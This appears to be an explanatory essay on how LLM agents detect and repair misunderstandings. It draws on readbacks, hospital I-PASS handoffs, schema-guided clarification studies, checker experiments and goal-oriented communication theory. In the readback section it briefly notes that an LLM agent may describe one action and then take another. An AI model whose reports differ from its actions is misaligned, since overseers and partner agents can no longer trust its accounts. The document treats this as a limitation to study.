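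Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain conversation with the example of two pianists playing a duet. The pianists have to play the same Mozart piece and match each other's timing and loudness. Both tasks require common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and take each other to share. To stay together, they also have to update that common ground "moment by moment".

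Finding and repairing a misreading doesn't require perfect understanding. *Grounding in Multi-modal Task-Oriented Collaboration* summarises an account in which partners try to reach the mutual belief that they have understood each other well enough "for the current purpose". The definition of a semantic interface mismatch likewise excludes misreadings that don't affect what the receiver does.

Partners use evidence of varying strength to judge whether a message has been understood. A listener can show what they have understood, acknowledge the message, carry on with the next expected step, or keep paying attention. The next expected step can mislead, as when the crew of Avianca flight 52 quickly got a clearance that fit both meanings of "priority".

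### What a readback confirms

Pilots read a controller's clearance back aloud, and the controller listens for mistakes. If the controller clears a plane to descend to 5,000 feet and the pilot reads back 3,000, the controller can correct the pilot before the plane gets too low. Readback suits this case because the likely error is a misheard number, and both sides agree on what the number means.

It does much less against a difference in convention. Suppose B receives a message m, decodes it, and honestly encodes the result again for the readback. B's two rules are consistent with each other, so if m is a message B could have sent itself, the result is m again:

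e_B(d_B(m)) = m

The two hospital agents use opposite priority scales. A sends a case with priority 1, and B, which handles priority 1 cases last, reads back "priority 1". A sees its own words repeated correctly and has no reason to object. The greenhouse controller would likewise read back "30".

A readback can expose the difference if the receiver states what it is about to do without using the disputed term. If B answers "I will put this patient behind the nine who are waiting", A can see the mistake. The error would go unnoticed only if the agents also disagreed about "behind" in exactly the way that hides it. But such a readback tests only the consequences B states, and an LLM agent may describe one action and then take another.

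### Structured handoffs in hospitals

When a hospital doctor's shift ends, another doctor takes over the patients and has to learn about them quickly. I-PASS is a method for this handoff, named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over restates the main points.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested the I-PASS handoff method in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, on wards where junior doctors were training in paediatrics. Researchers recorded errors for six months, the hospitals spent six months introducing I-PASS, and researchers recorded errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

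| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. The changes in unpreventable harm and in medication errors were too small to distinguish from chance. If the patients had been healthier in the second period or the nurses had recorded less, unpreventable harm would probably have fallen too, so these are less likely to explain the improvement. Handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

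The study had no separate control hospitals, so it can't show that I-PASS caused the whole improvement. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in, although the two doctors who classified each suspected error did not. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. One hospital went from 54 errors per 100 admissions to 30, and without it the overall drop would have been 17 per cent instead of 23.

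The study also can't separate the effects of the programme's parts. The hospitals introduced the mnemonic with a two-hour workshop, role-playing, an online module, training for senior doctors, observation with feedback, and a publicity campaign. Readbacks became more common, but so did every other element the researchers counted, including contingency plans and statements of how ill the patient was. Those elements supply information that might otherwise be missing, which is different from correcting a misreading. The researchers recorded whether a readback took place and how much correction it needed, but they didn't report how many medical errors those corrections prevented.

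In a later study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still markedly better after 18 months. Readmissions within 30 and 90 days did not change significantly, but readmission has many causes besides the handoff, so this is only weak evidence against I-PASS.

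### Questions guided by a schema

Besides reading back its interpretation, the receiver can ask a question before it settles on one. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such questions into the protocol that agents use. The agents first agree on a schema that both support, such as one for travel, and the receiver then compares each message with it. If a message asks for a flight from LAX to New York next Tuesday, the receiver can fill in the origin and the date. Because New York has several airports, the receiver sends back a formal query about the destination field.

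The researchers, all of whom work at Cisco, compared three ways of handling a request:

- **Guess:** the model answers at once and can't ask anything.
- **Free clarification:** the model decides whether to ask a question in ordinary language.
- **Schema-guided:** the model marks each field as clear, ambiguous or missing, and the protocol sends a query for each field that isn't clear.

They tested these on general-knowledge questions, many of which had more than one valid reading, and on flight bookings, some of which left the choice of airline open. A program that knew the intended meaning answered the models' questions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, a weaker model whose weights Google has published. The table gives the percentage of correct results:

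| Task | Model | Guess | Free clarification | Schema-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | Sonnet | 35 | 44 | 52 |
| | Gemma | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| Unambiguous questions | Sonnet | 69 | 73 | 69 |
| | Gemma | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ambiguous bookings | Sonnet | 0 | 67 | 72 |
| | Gemma | 16 | 75 | 88 |
| Unambiguous bookings | Sonnet | 23 | 33 | 66 |
| | Gemma | 29 | 52 | 86 |

The schema-guided version beat guessing by 13 to 72 points on every ambiguous task. Its lead over free clarification was smaller, from 5 to 13 points. On Sonnet's ambiguous bookings, that lead was three bookings out of only 57.

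Much of the gain on flights probably comes from asking for missing details rather than correcting misreadings. The schema-guided version also did far better on bookings that the researchers classed as unambiguous, where the choice of airline was already settled. It could ask about any missing field, and a model that has to guess a missing detail will often get it wrong.

#### What happens without the list of meanings

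The schema did two things at once: it made the receiver go through a fixed procedure, and it supplied a list of candidate values for the ambiguous field. To separate these, Fleming and colleagues ran Sonnet through the same procedure without the list. They used all the bookings and a sample of 300 questions, so some scores differ slightly from those above:

| Task | Guess | With the list | Without the list |
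|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 33 | 51 | 35 |
| Unambiguous questions | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Ambiguous bookings | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Unambiguous bookings | 23 | 66 | 67 |

Removing the list eliminated nearly all of the gain on ambiguous questions but changed almost nothing on bookings. The researchers say this is because the two tasks require the model to notice different things. A model can notice that a booking names no airline even if it doesn't know which airlines exist. The question "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" is ambiguous because England won the men's cricket tournament that year, South Africa the men's rugby and the United States the women's football. Without the list, which supplied the other readings, a model that thinks only of cricket would not realise that it should ask which tournament is meant.

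The dataset came with a list of the valid readings of each question, which limits how far the result applies to agents in ordinary use. Most instructions that one agent writes to another have no such list, and if engineers could foresee every reading, they could often reword the instruction instead.

The scores may also be higher than a real exchange would produce. The program that answered the queries was always right, whereas another agent might misread the query or not know the answer. The researchers ran each test once. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected text or the expected text contained it, and they didn't check that rule against human judgement. They were also evaluating their own protocol. The ablation is more trustworthy than the rest because it weakens their case for the schema on one of the two tasks.

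### Do agents ask when they should?

There seems to be little direct evidence on this, but the number of times each version called the model in the same experiment offers a clue. Guessing takes one call, while asking a question takes at least two, because the model needs another call to use the reply. With free clarification, Sonnet averaged 1.10 calls on ambiguous questions, so it asked for clarification on at most one in ten of them. It averaged 2.93 calls on ambiguous bookings, which suggests that it asked for clarification on most of them.

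Gemma asked more often than Sonnet did, but it asked almost as often on unambiguous questions (1.24 calls on average) as on ambiguous ones (1.31). Telling such a model to ask more would mainly produce more unnecessary questions.

In principle the decision is simple. If p is the probability of a misreading, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of asking, then an agent that can expect a correct answer should ask when:

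p × L > c

Suppose a booking for the wrong airport costs 200 dollars to fix and asking a question costs 1 dollar in delay. The agent should then ask if it sees more than a 0.5 per cent chance that it has misunderstood. That chance is hard to estimate. An agent that can think of only one reading will put it close to zero, however expensive a mistake would be, so it is least likely to ask about the misreadings it is most confident in.

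*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to real conversation. A person and GPT-4.1, now an old model, work on a joint task that they can solve only through repeated dialogue, action, clarification and repair. The task is meant to draw out the patterns of interaction that psychological theories of grounding predict, and the benchmark measures, among other things, how efficiently the partners communicate. Two models might behave differently from a person and a model.

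### Checking moves against the world

An agent that doesn't ask may still discover its mistake when one of its actions fails. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a puzzle in which two agents on opposite sides of a table must put objects into the right bins. Each can reach only part of the table and knows only some of the rules, such as "the bear and the car go in the same bin". On each turn an agent can move an object, share a rule or ask for one, depending on what the researchers allow.

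The researchers also built a checker that needed no training. The model proposed four actions, and the checker selected the first that was physically possible, didn't repeat known information and fitted the rules the agent had. The table shows how often pairs of agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that the researchers had trained on the game, solved 300 new puzzles:

| What both agents could do | Without the checker | With the checker |
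|---|---|---|
| Share rules and ask for them | 59% | 89% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 57% | 83% |
| Share, but not ask | 37% | 65% |
| Neither | 85% | 94% |

Asking worked better than volunteering information. An agent knows what it lacks but has to guess what its partner lacks, and 79 per cent of the rules shared by agents that could only volunteer information were redundant. But when agents could do both, about 15 per cent of their questions concerned something they already knew, and about 13 per cent went unanswered. Pairs did especially badly when one agent could only ask and the other could only volunteer, solving 41 per cent of the puzzles even with the checker.

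The checker raised success by 10 to 40 points across all models and settings. But it did some of the agents' reasoning for them. If A belongs in the same row as B, and B in the same row as C, the checker worked out that A and C share a row and rejected moves that broke this rule. The gain is therefore evidence that an outside check helps, not that the agents can find their own errors. Such a checker would catch a misread message only if the misreading contradicted other information the agent had.

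The most surprising result is in the bottom row of the table, where agents that couldn't communicate at all did best. These agents also didn't write out their reasoning. When they did, their success rate without the checker fell to 38 per cent. The silent agents succeeded by trial and error. They put an object in a bin, and if the game rejected it, they tried another. In games with 30 human partners, silent agents won 91 per cent of the time and fully communicative ones 92 per cent, in about the same number of steps. But games with silent agents had nearly twice as many rejected placements, and people found these agents more confusing.

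Trial and error works in this puzzle because a rejected placement is obvious and costs only one move.

### Reaching a goal without a shared language

Two parties with no shared conventions can in theory use trial and error to communicate. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication I*, asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) generalised the answer in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, which counts communication as successful if it achieves a goal, even if neither party has learned the other's language.

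In their model, a user wants to change something in the world or learn something about it, and a server can help. One example is a computer that has to print a page without having been told which format the printer accepts. An imaginary referee watches the world and decides whether the user has reached the goal.

The user can't see the referee's verdict, so it needs a substitute that the theory calls sensing. This is a test that the user can carry out itself and that returns 1 for progress and 0 for a lack of it. The test has to meet two conditions:

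- **Safety:** if the user is failing, the test keeps returning 0 from time to time, however long the attempt goes on.
- **Viability:** with a suitable server, the test returns 0 only a finite number of times.

Neither is any use alone. A test that always returns 0 is safe, and one that always returns 1 is viable.

With a good test, the user can try interpretations in turn:

1. List the possible ways of dealing with the server, with the most plausible first.
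2. Act on the first one.
3. Drop it when the test shows that it is failing, and go on to the next.
4. Keep any interpretation for which the test goes on showing progress.

Goldreich and colleagues prove that this eventually works with any server that could have helped some user on the list, provided that user had a safe test that kept showing progress. For example, if one of the listed formats works with a printer, a computer that tries each format in turn will eventually be able to print.

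In *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan describes a tourist who asks a resident for directions and gets a reply in a language the tourist doesn't know. The reply means "straight, straight, straight, then right". The tourist hears two different words and guesses that they mean two of "left", "right" and "straight". That leaves 3 × 2 = 6 possible routes, and the tourist can try each from the same starting point until one leads to the destination. A tourist who wouldn't recognise the destination could follow a wrong route without ever knowing it.

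#### How expensive is it?

The number of interpretations grows quickly. Ten unknown words with ten possible meanings can be matched in 3,628,800 ways. Goldreich and colleagues also prove that, in general, no cleverer method avoids a high cost. They imagine a server that ignores every message unless it begins with a secret password of ℓ binary digits. All wrong passwords produce the same silence, so a failure tells the user nothing except to try another. In the simplest case, where every round without success counts as an error, there is always some password for which the user should expect at least this many errors:

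2^(ℓ − 2)

For a password of 20 digits, that is 262,144.

Most misreadings between LLM agents are far easier than this, because both agents know English and a sensible list of interpretations is short. For "prioritise urgent cases", the list might contain only severity and time. But the theory's guarantee holds only if the right interpretation is on the list. If a question about the World Cup is about rugby, an agent that never thinks of rugby can try every interpretation on its list and still not reach the intended question.

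The theory also assumes that the user and the world understand each other perfectly, so misunderstanding can arise only between user and server. But LLM agents often learn about the world from other agents' messages. If B reports that it "handled the case according to its priority", A's test of progress depends on "priority", the same disputed word that was in the original instruction. A better test would be to look up when a doctor saw the patient.

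### Actions that nobody can repeat

An agent that tries interpretations in turn will act on some wrong ones. A printer that spoils three pages before it finds the right format has done little harm if it then works for years. The theory allows for these errors by counting an infinite series of tasks as a success if only finitely many of them fail.

If a goal allows only one attempt, a user who acts on a wrong interpretation has no chance to try another. Goldreich and colleagues show that the user has to be able to sense success before the last step, since detecting failure afterwards can't change anything. The Mars Climate Orbiter had one chance to enter orbit around Mars. Its navigators could have detected the unit error during the cruise from onboard data they didn't know they had, but by the time the engine fired on arrival, it was too late to correct the error.

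In the theory, a user may be able to get round this by practising on small cases that don't count, resetting the server between them so that nothing carries over. Goldreich and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the number of errors on real tasks then stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the size of those tasks, because the practice cases have already ruled out the bad interpretations.

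An agent can test its reading of an instruction before it deletes or sends anything. Suppose one agent tells another to "delete the old backups", meaning those that a newer copy has replaced, but the receiver takes "old" to mean more than a month old. If the receiver first lists the files it intends to delete, the sender may notice the only copy of last year's accounts among them. A trial run can reveal the misreading only if the two readings give different results. If every backup in a test folder has been replaced and is more than a month old, the list will look right under either reading.
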